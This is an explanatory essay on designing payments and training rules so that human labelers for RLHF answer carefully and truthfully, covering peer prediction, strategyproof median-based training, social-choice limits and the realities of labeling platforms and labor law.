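The larger gap is only weak evidence that golden questions are better at identifying accurate labelers. Each labeler answered only seven other questions, so the 4.1-point difference between the gaps is less than a third of a question per person. With 45 labelers per group, chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

Liu and colleagues suggest that golden questions may also encourage care, but the experiment can't establish this. Every labeler could earn a bonus, so there was no comparison group without one. Golden questions would also produce a larger gap even if they had no effect on care. They test the same skill as the other seven questions, so someone who misjudges safety on a golden question is likely to misjudge it on others, while following an explicit instruction requires only attention.

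The seven other pairs had fairly clear answers too. A reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 90 percent in each case. This made accuracy measurable, but it means the results don't show how labelers behave when the choice between two outputs is a matter of taste.

### Why paying for agreement fails

For questions of taste, peer prediction pays labelers without an answer key, based on how their answers relate to other labelers' answers. The simplest version pays two labelers if they give the same answer, so they can earn more by following a shared rule than by answering honestly. On the pair about the presentation, two honest labelers agree only 61 percent of the time, while two who always choose whichever output appears first agree every time.

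Paying for agreement can also encourage lying even when labelers don't coordinate. A labeler who prefers the blunt answer but knows that most people prefer the warm one has a 73 percent chance of matching an honest colleague if they choose the warm answer and a 27 percent chance if they truthfully choose the blunt one.

### A bonus for one match and a penalty for another

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, avoid the first problem by subtracting a penalty for agreeing with a third labeler. Suppose labeler *i* compares outputs $a$ and $a'$. The company finds a third output, $a''$, a labeler *j* who compared $a''$ with $a'$, and a labeler *k* who compared $a''$ with $a$. Each report $s$ is 1 if the labeler prefers the first output in the pair and −1 if they prefer the second. Labeler *i* receives

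$$M_i = s_i s_j - s_i s_k = 2\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] - \mathbf{1}[s_i = s_k]\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The payment is therefore 2, 0 or −2.

Let $a$ be the warm answer about the presentation, $a'$ the blunt one, and $a''$ a funny one. The table shows what labeler *i* receives for each possible report.

| Labeler *j* prefers | Labeler *k* prefers | Payment for reporting warm | Payment for reporting blunt |
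|---|---|---|---|
| funny to blunt | warm to funny | 2 | −2 |
| funny to blunt | funny to warm | 0 | 0 |
| blunt to funny | warm to funny | 0 | 0 |
| blunt to funny | funny to warm | −2 | 2 |

In the first row, the other two reports rank warm above funny and funny above blunt. If labeler *i* then ranks blunt above warm, the three reports form a circle. Labeler *i* loses 2 exactly when their report completes such a circle. Chen and colleagues show that maximizing the payment is equivalent to maximizing the chance that the three reports fit into one ranking.

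Suppose the three outputs have scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the Bradley-Terry model, and labeler *i* considers all six ways of assigning these scores to the outputs equally likely. Labeler *i* reads the first pair and prefers the warm answer, which is evidence that the warm answer has a high score and the blunt one a low score. They should now believe that *j* prefers funny to blunt with probability 0.582, and that *k* prefers funny to warm with probability 0.418. The honest report, warm, has an expected payment of 2 × (0.582 − 0.418), or 0.33, and reporting blunt has an expected payment of −0.33.

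If everyone always picks the first output, the bonus and the penalty cancel and everyone gets zero. Random answers also earn zero on average. Chen and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is an equilibrium in their model and that no other equilibrium in which all labelers use the same strategy pays more. The equilibrium in which everyone reports the opposite of what they prefer pays the same amount, and no payment rule can rule this out without more advance knowledge of people's preferences.

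The company can multiply all payments by a positive number and add an amount that depends only on the other two reports. Any other change to the formula would make lying worthwhile in some case where it now isn't. Adding 2, for example, makes the possible payments 0, 2 and 4, so labelers never owe money. The company must also arrange for different labelers to compare the right pairs, which can require up to six times as many comparisons as it had planned. If it has generated only two outputs for each prompt, it needs a third.

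### What labelers must have in common

The proof relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people prefer $a$ to $a'$ and $a'$ to $a''$ more than half the time, they must prefer $a$ to $a''$ by a larger majority than in either of those comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. In the example, outputs one point apart split labelers 73 to 27, and outputs two points apart split them 88 to 12.

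Real preferences may not follow this pattern. It is easy to compare an output with a copy that has one added mistake, but it can be hard to compare two outputs that differ in a dozen ways, even if one is better overall. Chen and colleagues give an example in which people choose the better of two neighboring items 90 percent of the time but prefer the best item to the worst only 60 percent of the time. Everyone still agrees on the order, but an honest labeler would expect to lose 0.21 per comparison, and a dishonest one would expect to gain the same amount.

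The proof also assumes that labelers are alike before they see the outputs and have no reason to expect one output to be more popular than another. Suppose instead that everyone knows the scores are 1 for warm, 0.5 for funny and 0 for blunt. A labeler who prefers the blunt answer knows that others will prefer funny to blunt with probability 0.622 and funny to warm with probability 0.378. On average, they lose 0.49 by telling the truth and earn 0.49 by reporting warm. So although the scheme removes the incentive for everyone to give the same answer without reading, it can still penalize an honest minority.

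Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for polarized questions such as political opinions. They consider their assumption reasonable for judging the quality of LLM outputs, where they expect wide agreement. People may agree widely about accuracy or clarity, but they are less likely to agree about tone.

Labelers may also coordinate on something other than their preferences. If everyone picks the longer output, their reports always fit into one ranking, from longest to shortest. The payment is then 2 when the third output's length falls between those of the other two, which happens a third of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average payment is 0.67, twice what honest labelers earn in the example. A labeler who expects others to go by length earns the most by doing the same. The proof doesn't cover this case because labelers in the model know only which output in a pair they prefer. Real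 labelers can also see which output is longer, and they might settle on this shortcut without communicating.

### Sushi rankings and listening records

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on existing data by calculating what people would have earned. They first used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women of similar age and regional background. For each woman, they drew 100 random sets of three kinds and two other people, derived the comparisons from the rankings, and averaged the payments. With the real rankings, 76 percent of the women had a positive average payment, compared with about half when everyone's comparisons were replaced with random answers. The overall average was 0.137. A woman who answered at random while the others were truthful did worse than with her real ranking.

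The result held even without selecting similar people. Among all 5,000 people in the dataset, 78.5 percent had a positive average, and the overall average was 0.138. The result also held when the assumption about preferences was only approximately true. Among the 249 women, majority preferences never formed a cycle, but only 69 percent of the sets of three met the stronger condition.

Even so, nearly a quarter of the women would have earned nothing or lost money by reporting honestly over 100 comparisons. Some would have been unlucky, since individual payments range from −2 to 2, but women with unusual tastes would have done worse on average.

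The other dataset covers 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and their friendships. The question was whether a user listened to a particular artist. The formula pays users for giving the same answer as a friend and penalizes them for matching someone who isn't a friend, on the assumption that friends have more similar tastes. For Lady Gaga, whom 32 percent listened to, honest answers would have earned 0.37 on average, and 76 percent of users would have had positive payments. Random answers would have earned close to zero. Honest answers about the Beatles would have earned only 0.14 on average, and the method worked less well for less popular artists.

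No labeler in either dataset knew about the payments or had a reason to lie. The calculations show that labelers' real tastes are similar enough for honest answers to earn more than random ones, but not whether labelers would understand the formula or find a profitable shortcut, such as judging responses by their length.

### Making labelers both careful and truthful

Chen and colleagues assume that labelers already know which answer they prefer, but labelers have to read both answers before they can form a preference. If honest reporting earns 0.33 more than guessing and each unit is worth ten cents, a labeler gains about three cents by reading, and would still guess if reading took five minutes. The company could raise the payments to cover this effort, and Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier methods could extend their scheme to a choice between effort and no effort. More levels of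 effort would require further assumptions.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan treat effort and truthfulness as parts of a single choice, under the same assumptions that developers make when they fit reward models. They propose a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and list three properties that a good scheme should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility, and Effort Competitiveness. The names suggest that labelers shouldn't be able to settle on answering without information, that truthful reporting should be an equilibrium in some form, and that effort should be rewarded. These properties are still aims rather than results, since they write in the abstract that they "hope to prove" the framework can satisfy all three.

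### What a fast payment can't deter

All these schemes let the company pay long before training ends. It can score repeats and golden questions as soon as a labeler finishes, and it can calculate a peer payment once two other reports are in. The payments don't depend on the policy, so the company can't reduce them later by choosing harder test prompts.

Labelers can't always check that they were paid correctly, however. Someone who keeps a record of their answers can count mismatched repeats, and the company can show them the two anonymous reports that determined a peer payment. To let them check a payment based on golden questions, the company would have to reveal which questions were golden and which answers it considers right, and it could then no longer reuse those questions safely.

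The bigger weakness concerns labelers who want to steer the model. They can answer golden questions correctly, collect the full bonus, and misreport only on matters of taste, which have no answer key. Peer prediction lowers their pay for such misreporting, but perhaps not by enough to deter them. The labeler described earlier, who exaggerates by always choosing the blunt answer, reports falsely in 27 comparisons out of 100. If every comparison worked like the example with three outputs, each false answer would lower the labeler's pay by 0.65 units on average. At ten cents per unit, the labeler would give up less than $2 per 100 comparisons to influence a model that millions of people might use.

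The company could make each unit worth a dollar, which would raise the cost to about $18. Honest labelers would then gain or lose up to $2 on a single comparison, and gain 33 cents on average. The penalty would still not depend on how much a false answer changes the policy, whereas a VCG charge rises with the harm to others. Labelers could therefore lie only on the comparisons that matter most to them, and the penalty would be no higher there than on any others. Contractors who will never use the model have no such reason to give up even a small bonus. The main risks with them are guessing and shared shortcuts.

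## The case for changing the training rule instead of paying

A developer could avoid paying or charging labelers for honesty by choosing a strategyproof training rule, under which no labeler gains by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues choose such a rule because they consider financial incentives "often impractical in real-world applications". They don't elaborate, but two reasons are the complicated billing that Hao and Duan complain about and the long wait for a VCG charge.

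In the model, labelers care about what the finished policy does. Each labeler answers a fixed set of comparisons, and the developer wants the policy with the highest total value to all the labelers.

### How labelers can mislead existing methods

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each output by a list of features, such as warmth and brevity. A labeler's score for an output is a weighted sum of these features, and labelers differ in their weights. Suppose one labeler gives warmth a weight of 1 and ignores brevity, while another does the opposite. The developer picks the answer with the higher total score, choosing between a balanced answer, with 0.5 of each feature, and an effusive one, with 0.75 of warmth and no brevity. If both labelers are truthful, the balanced answer wins by 1 to 0.75 and is worth 0.5 to the labeler who likes warmth. If that labeler pretends to give brevity a weight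 of −1, the balanced answer's total falls to 0.5. The developer then picks the effusive answer, which is worth 0.75 to that labeler.

This lie works against both Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximizes the total while allowing for estimation errors, and MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the least satisfied labeler. Suppose the other labeler gives both features a weight of 0.5. The least satisfied labeler then gets 0.5 from the balanced answer and 0.375 from the effusive one. If the labeler who likes warmth pretends to dislike brevity, that labeler appears to get nothing from the balanced answer, and the developer switches to the effusive one.

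A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose nine of ten labelers each value a helpful answer at 0.11, for a total of almost 1, and get nothing from a useless answer full of bullet points. The tenth labeler gets nothing from the helpful answer and values the useless one at 0.01, but claims to value it at 1, the most the method allows. The useless answer then appears slightly better than the helpful one, and the true total drops from about 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that one strategic labeler can make the policy arbitrarily bad. Their example requires the other nine to have weak preferences, at about a ninth of the permitted strength. If they valued the helpful answer as much as the method allows, one liar couldn't outweigh them.

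Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels into one reward model, has a similar weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that such pooling implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose two labelers rank four answers in the order warm, funny, blunt, off-topic, and a third agrees except for preferring funny to warm. The warm answer gets 8 points and the funny one 7. If the third labeler falsely ranks the warm answer last, it drops to 6 points and the funny answer wins.

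### The price of a fully truthful rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof training rule without payments can achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total in the worst case, where *k* is the number of labelers. More labels don't help, because the limit applies even if the developer knows every labeler's reported preferences exactly.

The proof uses any strategyproof training rule to build an election in which ten voters rank a list of outputs. It converts each ranking into scores by giving the voter's favorite 1, their second choice 0.99, and every other output a score close to zero. It then applies the training rule to these scores and declares the selected output the winner. Since no labeler can gain by lying to the training rule, no voter can gain by lying in the election.

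Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and chance plays no part, the only strategyproof voting rule is a dictatorship, which always selects one particular voter's favorite. To be strategyproof without using chance, the training rule must therefore either follow one labeler's preferences or limit its choice to at most two outputs.

A rule that obeys one labeler and a rule that can select only two outputs can both choose badly. Suppose the rule obeys labeler 1, whose favorite is output A, worth 1 to them, and whose second choice is output B, worth 0.99. The other nine labelers like B best, at 1, and A least, at 0. The rule selects A, for a total value of 1, when B would have given 9.99. A rule that can select only two outputs can do even worse, because all ten labelers may agree that some other output is best and that those two are nearly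 worthless.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the limit. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules restricted to two options. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favorite, but they all have the same second choice. That compromise is worth 9.9 in total, while any labeler's favorite is worth about 1. A randomly chosen dictator will never pick the compromise. The rules restricted to two options could pick it, but if there are many possible compromises, there is at least one that they will almost never pick, and it may be the one everybody likes.

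The proof allows labelers to have any preferences. If the ten labelers largely agreed, obeying one of them would do little harm. The limit matters most when a developer deliberately recruits people with different values, because the model then has to find compromises between them.

Payments avoid the limit by charging labelers for their choices. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes any strategyproof rule as in effect giving each labeler their favorite policy from a menu that depends only on the other labelers' reports. The dictator in the example can choose A or B without paying, and takes A to gain 0.01 even though the others lose 9. A VCG charge would make A cost 9 more than B, so the dictator would choose B.

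### Using a median instead of an average

To get better results without payments, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm relies on the median, which resists exaggeration as the middle request did in the thermostat example. Suppose three labelers give warmth weights of −1, 0.5 and 2. Both the average and the median are 0.5, so the developer should make the model warmer. If the labeler who dislikes warmth reports −10 instead of −1, the average falls to −2.5 and the model becomes colder, but the median is still 0.5. That labeler could change the median only by reporting a weight above 0.5, which would raise it and make the model even warmer.

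The algorithm is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's own labels as probable as possible. The developer proceeds in five steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the labels could plausibly have come from.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's range and take the median for each feature. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a set of plausible medians.
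4. Give each policy the lowest score it gets under any of these medians.
5. Train the policy for which this lowest score is highest.

The pessimism in the last two steps keeps the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because of an estimation error.

The median prevents lying only if the policy can combine the features freely. If warmth and brevity each range from −1 to 1, the policy must be able to achieve every pair of values in that range, so that the possibilities form a square, or a box when there are more features. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Each feature becomes a separate vote between more and less, and a labeler who votes against their real preference can make the result worse for themselves but never better.

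Without the box, labelers can gain by exaggerating even under a median. For example, the developer might have only the balanced and effusive answers to choose from. Three labelers give warmth weights of 1, 0.5 and 2, and brevity weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, respectively. With the median weights of 1 and 0.6, the balanced answer scores 0.80 and the effusive answer scores 0.75. The first labeler slightly prefers the effusive answer and can make it win by reporting a warmth weight of 2, which raises the median for warmth to 2. Real outputs often involve such trade-offs, since it is hard to write an answer that is both very reassuring and very short.

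Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm would be exactly strategyproof if labelers could report their weights directly. But labelers never state their weights, and the developer has to estimate them from noisy comparisons, so a labeler may gain by exaggerating to avoid being misread. Someone whose true weight on warmth is 0.1 might appear to dislike it if the margin of error is 0.3. Answering as though the weight were 1 ensures that the developer gets the direction right. This kind of lie is fairly harmless, because Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their guarantee about the quality of the policy still holds when labelers exaggerate in this way.

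They limit what labeler *i* can gain by lying to

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, δ is the small probability that the limit fails, and $C$ is a constant. $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the possible policies. For example, $\kappa_i$ is large for a labeler who has only compared warm answers with other warm answers, because those comparisons reveal little about their view of warmth. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit. This guarantee requires every labeler's data to cover every policy that a lie might produce, whereas ordinary guarantees for RLHF require data about the best policy only. If the developer settles for equilibrium truthfulness, the data only need to cover the policy that honest labels would produce.

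The guarantee can be empty because the constant $C$ contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of scores. The factor is about 5 if scores can range from −1 to 1, and about 150 if they can range from −5 to 5. In the second case, with 10 features and 1,000 comparisons per labeler, the limit on the gain from lying is at least 15 before accounting for coverage, although no change of policy could be worth more than 10 to anyone. Reducing the limit to 1 would take more than 200,000 comparisons per labeler. Actual incentives to lie may be far smaller, but the proof doesn't show that they are.

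A second formula limits how far the policy falls short of the best one. Leaving out logarithms and constants, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the labelers' data cover the best policy. The first term arises because the median differs from the average, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of labelers. If a developer went from 10 labelers to 40, the first term would halve, but each labeler would have to answer 16 times as many comparisons just to keep the second term from growing. The factor $k$ remains even if all labelers want exactly the same thing.

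The first term also depends on an assumption about how opinions vary. The proof in Kleine Buening and colleagues' preprint assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of labelers grows. This is true if their weights are spread symmetrically, but it can be false if a minority feels more strongly than the majority. If 60 percent of labelers give warmth a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it −2, the average is −0.2 and the median is 1, however many labelers there are. The algorithm would make the model as warm as possible, even though the coldest possible model would score highest when all the labelers' weights are added up. The preprint contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how common such cases are or how the algorithm performs on real labels.

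For factual questions, a median also discards expertise. Hao and Duan prove that its average regret can stay above zero forever, even if everyone reports truthfully. For example, if one labeler can see the congested road and reports a probability of 1, while two others guess 0.5 and 0.4, the median is 0.5. The platform makes the same error in every such round, even though one labeler is always right.

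### When ordinary RLHF resembles a vote

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* contains a more favorable result for RLHF as developers already practice it. Suppose the finished model chooses between two outputs at a time, drawn from the same mix of pairs that labelers compared, and labelers' scores are again weighted sums of features. Pooled RLHF then gives every labeler the same average benefit as a model that picks a labeler at random for each request and copies their choice.

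In the first example of steering, nine of the ten labelers pick the warm answer 73 percent of the time, and the tenth picks it 27 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, the model gives the warm answer 68 percent of the time, and the tenth labeler can reduce this to 66 percent by always marking the blunt answer. But if labelers always chose the answer they preferred, the nine would always choose the warm answer and the tenth would always choose the blunt one, so the model would give the warm answer 90 percent of the time. The tenth labeler would already be using all their influence by answering honestly. A labeler could then lie only by choosing the answer they like less, which would make the model give that answer more often.

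This seems to contradict the finding about the Borda count, where a labeler who never wavered gained by ranking the warm answer last. The difference is in how the developer uses the scores. If the developer trains the model to give the top-scoring answer every time, the lie replaces the warm answer with the funny one. If the model chooses between two randomly drawn answers in proportion to the labels, it gives the funny answer 7 times in 18 whether or not the labeler lies. The lie reduces the warm answer's share from 8 in 18 to 6 in 18 and adds 1 in 18 to each of the blunt and off-topic answers, which the labeler likes less than the warm one. The result therefore doesn't cover a developer whose fine-tuning amplifies the labels.

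The result is compatible with the 1/*k* limit because it concerns a different kind of decision. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies when a rule must pick one winner from three or more options and voters may rank them in any order. In the more favorable setting, the model makes many separate two-way choices, and nobody can manipulate a simple vote between two options. The box assumption behind the median algorithm similarly splits the policy into separate decisions about each feature.

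Counting votes still ignores how much each labeler cares. Suppose nine labelers prefer the warm answer by 0.01 each, and the tenth prefers the blunt one by 1. A model that copies a random labeler gives the warm answer 90 percent of the time, which is worse for the group than flipping a coin. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that the worst-case loss from copying a random labeler has no upper limit. With a VCG charge and no penalty for changing the model, the tenth labeler could get the blunt answer by paying 0.09, the total the others lose.

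Calculations on real choices suggest such extreme cases may be uncommon. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from existing data on their choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and LLM responses. In all four datasets, the strategyproof rule lost only a limited part of the best achievable total, and less where majorities were larger. For LLM responses, with 2,387 labelers, the rule left some people worse off than random answers would have, but so did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total.

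These estimates reduce each LLM response to 15 features, so they may miss some of what people cared about. Both approaches are limited by using a fixed list of features. The guarantees are exact if the developer keeps the model's internal representation of outputs fixed and trains only a final layer. If training also changes the representation, as full fine-tuning does, the guarantees hold only approximately.

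### Labelers without a stake

Changing the training rule removes the problem of settlement, because the developer can pay a fixed wage as soon as labelers finish. Labelers still have to trust that the developer will use the rule it announced, since they can't easily tell from the finished model whether the developer took a median or an average.

However, a strategyproof rule does nothing to discourage carelessness in contractors who will never use the model, since they get nothing from any policy.

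Careless answers can also distort a median. In the example with warmth weights of −1, 0.5 and 2, suppose the labeler with the weight of 2 flips coins. Their estimated weight will be close to zero, so the median will fall from 0.5 to about zero, and the developer can no longer tell whether to make the model warmer. If more than half the labelers flip coins, the median will be close to zero for every feature.

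The developer could combine a strategyproof training rule with bonuses for answering repeated questions consistently and golden questions correctly. The bonuses would encourage care, and the training rule would reduce the incentive to steer the model. But the bonuses must not depend on agreement about matters of taste, because that would again reward labelers for hiding unusual preferences.

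## What labeling operations allow

The proposals assume that a developer deals with its labelers directly, knows who gave each answer, and stays in touch with them until it has settled what it owes. Large developers often buy labels through a broker. Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelancers, and its clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes Mercor, Surge, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as similar brokers. Payments for truthful labeling and the record of who labeled what would usually have to pass through such a company.

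### Hiring, pay and the reasons for withholding it

Bianet reports that Mercor's applicants have a video interview with an AI avatar, and that the company claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of them. Toloka's platform Mindrift recruits many people despite having little work for them, according to an investigation supported by the Pulitzer Center.

Pay rates for labeling vary widely. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors who evaluate AI answers and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which draws on an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada. The median wage among 160 American data workers surveyed for the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* was $15 an hour. The sample is small and a union helped run the survey, so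 the figure is only a rough guide.

Labelers are usually paid soon after a client or platform accepts their work. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers are paid once the client approves a task. Outlier pays weekly, according to Plisio's *Outlier AI Review*, a company blog post. Developers may pay their suppliers more slowly. Anthropic's *inbound services agreement*, which isn't specific to labeling, lets a contractor invoice only for accepted work and postpones payment of any disputed amount until the dispute ends.

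Time limits cause many of the complaints about withheld pay. The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) describes a lawsuit against Surge alleging that labelers lost pay when they missed nearly impossible time limits. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports a former Scale employee's allegation that pay stopped once a task's allotted time ran out. Another plaintiff, Steve McKinney, says that Outlier promised him $25 an hour and paid a fraction of that.

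No court has confirmed these claims. Scale and its co-defendants deny breaking the law but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle the McKinney case. Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports Scale's statement that labelers know their rates before they accept a task.

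Platforms also withhold pay for suspected rule-breaking. Infobae reports that Outlier's terms let it suspend payments during an investigation and close an account without notice for any reason. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one Outlier worker says they had earned about $20 to $30 when the platform suspended their account for breaching its policy, and they received nothing.

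These lawsuits, terms and press accounts describe pay by the hour, by the task or by volume. None describes paying labelers according to how well a trained policy performed. Such a scheme could still exist, since little is public about the agreements between developers and brokers.

Labelers who have seen a platform suspend accounts will discount a bonus that arrives weeks later. If a labeler expects a 10 percent chance of losing the account before a $100 bonus is paid, the bonus is worth $90 to them. If the risk is the same whatever they answer, a proper scoring rule still makes truthful reporting the best strategy, because every possible payment shrinks by the same proportion. But if labelers believe that unusual answers make suspension more likely, they have an incentive to agree with whoever reviews their work.

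The work may also end before labelers can use the influence that Hao and Duan's scheme gives them in later rounds. Scale's older platform, Remotasks, left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Infobae reports that Scale first said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers never received it. A designer was labeling videos for Meta at $21 an hour when her project ended, and the same work reappeared days later under another name at $16 an hour.

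Outlier's *Community Guidelines* would make any payment based on results hard for labelers to check. They forbid labelers from keeping records of their work outside the platform or revealing who the customer is. A labeler who follows these rules can't count their own mismatched answers to repeated questions, let alone show that a developer has understated a policy's win rate.

### What the checks and the clock reward

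Paying labelers immediately, based on checks of their work, is closest to what platforms already do. Liu and colleagues describe expert review as the main method of quality control in current use. Outlier requires labelers to pass qualification tests where a project has them, and forbids them to use bots or open more than one account. The ban on multiple accounts would help Hao and Duan's scheme, because a labeler could otherwise escape a poor record by opening a new account.

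However, the pay often rewards speed. According to Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte*, Outlier gives labelers 20 minutes for a task and halves their rate of $20 an hour if they take longer. A labeler who submits after 20 minutes earns $6.67, while one who spends 25 minutes earns $4.17 if the lower rate applies to the whole task. A labeler who is still unsure which output is better as the limit approaches therefore has a financial reason to guess.

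According to CNA, a researcher who interviewed Outlier workers said the platform had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Working all 24 hours would leave about seven minutes per task. At ten cents per unit, Chen and colleagues' peer prediction formula pays an honest labeler less than $7 more than a guesser over 200 comparisons. The bonus is larger than that difference, so a labeler who can reach the target only by guessing would earn more by guessing.

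In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. A platform could therefore improve its labels by allowing more time per task, before it adopts any formula for rewarding honesty. It would have to pay for more hours, and some labelers would waste the extra time, which is presumably why the limits exist.

### Wages, bonuses and debts

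Whether a scheme may delay pay or charge labelers depends first on whether they are employees. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a law firm's account of the Scale AI settlement, explains that California presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business. The settlement doesn't decide whether Scale's labelers meet this test. Morse's *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026) reports that Mercor, which supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, wants an arbitrator to hear a similar dispute.

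California's Labor Code requires employers to pay employees most wages at least twice a month (section 204) and forbids them to take back wages already paid (section 221). A developer therefore couldn't hold back basic pay from early June until users' reactions arrive in mid-July. It also couldn't safely charge an employee $1.80 for an honest forecast that turned out wrong, as the quadratic penalty in the earlier example would require.

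The developer could offer a bonus on top of the wage, since an employee generally hasn't earned a bonus until its conditions are met. The bonus could be, for example, $10 minus ten times the quadratic loss, which would never be negative. A labeler who believes and reports a probability of 0.7 would then receive an average of $7.90 per comparison, instead of the $1 in the scheme that allowed debts. The developer could reduce all the amounts, but that would also reduce the reward for accuracy.

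Contractors have weaker protection than employees. New York's Freelance Isn't Free Act, which covers contracts worth at least $800, requires payment by the date in the contract, or within 30 days of completing the work if the contract names no date. A developer and a contractor could therefore agree on a later payment date in the contract. If a court later found that the contractor was really an employee, the stricter rules for employees would apply.

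### Splitting one result among many labelers

Suppose the developer solves these problems and pays labelers a share of the policy's performance. If it divides that share equally among $N$ labelers, each gets back at most $1/N$ of the value they add. With 500 labelers, even if the developer pays out the model's entire value, someone whose careful work makes the model worth $500 more receives only $1, which is too little to motivate an extra afternoon of reading.

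Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When a team divides exactly what it produces among its members, and each member's effort is burdensome and hidden, no division gives everyone a reason to work as hard as would be best for the team as a whole. His remedy involves an outsider who can pay out more or less than the team produces.

A developer can play that part by paying every labeler the full change in the model's value, minus a large fixed sum. The careful labeler would then gain the whole $500. But if luck moved the model's value by $100,000, each labeler's pay would move by the same amount, and the developer's total bill would move by $50 million. Contractors who earn $15 an hour can't bear that risk.

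Liu and colleagues mention earlier contracts that pay according to a trained model's accuracy. These contracts treat effort as the amount of data a person collects and assume every label is correct, so they don't address guessing. A VCG charge avoids dilution differently, by making each party pay for its own effect, but someone then has to determine that effect.

### Measuring one labeler's effect

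Assume, purely for illustration, that 500 labelers together raise a policy's win rate by 5 percentage points and contribute equally. One labeler's effect is then 0.01 points. To measure it, the developer trains a second policy without that labeler's answers and asks judges to compare the two. Since the policies are almost equally good, each comparison is close to a coin flip, and the standard error of the win rate after $n$ comparisons is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The effect equals two standard errors when

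$$2 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.0001, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 100{,}000{,}000$$

Even then, the measured difference would be less than two standard errors about half the time. If human judges took one minute per comparison and earned $15 an hour, measuring one labeler's effect would cost $25 million.

The developer needs far fewer judgments if the two policies usually give identical outputs. If they differ on only 1 percent of prompts, a million prompts are enough, and judges have to look at only 10,000 of them. But retraining usually changes the wording of long answers. Two training runs on the same labels also produce slightly different policies by chance, and this variation could easily exceed 0.01 points. Collecting more judgments doesn't remove it, so the developer would have to repeat the training many times, with and without the labeler's labels.

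Groups are much easier to measure because the number of comparisons needed falls with the square of the effect size. The same assumption gives the following figures if each group is paid the full value of its contribution and divides it equally among its members.

| Labelers in the group | Group's effect on the win rate | Comparisons needed | Share of their own contribution each labeler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
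| 1 | 0.01 points | 100 million | all of it |
| 10 | 0.1 points | 1 million | 1/10 |
| 100 | 1 point | 10,000 | 1/100 |
| 500 | 5 points | 400 | 1/500 |

Grouping makes the effect measurable but brings back the dilution. It suits brokers better than individual labelers. If three brokers each supplied a third of the labels, each would add about 1.7 points, which 3,600 comparisons could detect. A broker can also wait for a settlement, carry some risk and dispute the bill more easily than a freelancer can. The broker would still have to motivate its own labelers, most likely with the immediate checks that Liu and colleagues recommend.

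Influence functions can estimate one labeler's effect without training a second policy. They use the trained model's parameters to estimate how its error on a set of test examples would change if one training example counted slightly less. The developer can add up these estimates over all of a labeler's answers. Because the error is continuous, it can reflect a tiny effect that a count of wins and losses could miss. But the estimate is an approximation that works best for small changes, and the test examples also need labels. If pay depends on the estimate, labelers earn the most by agreeing with whoever labeled the test set.

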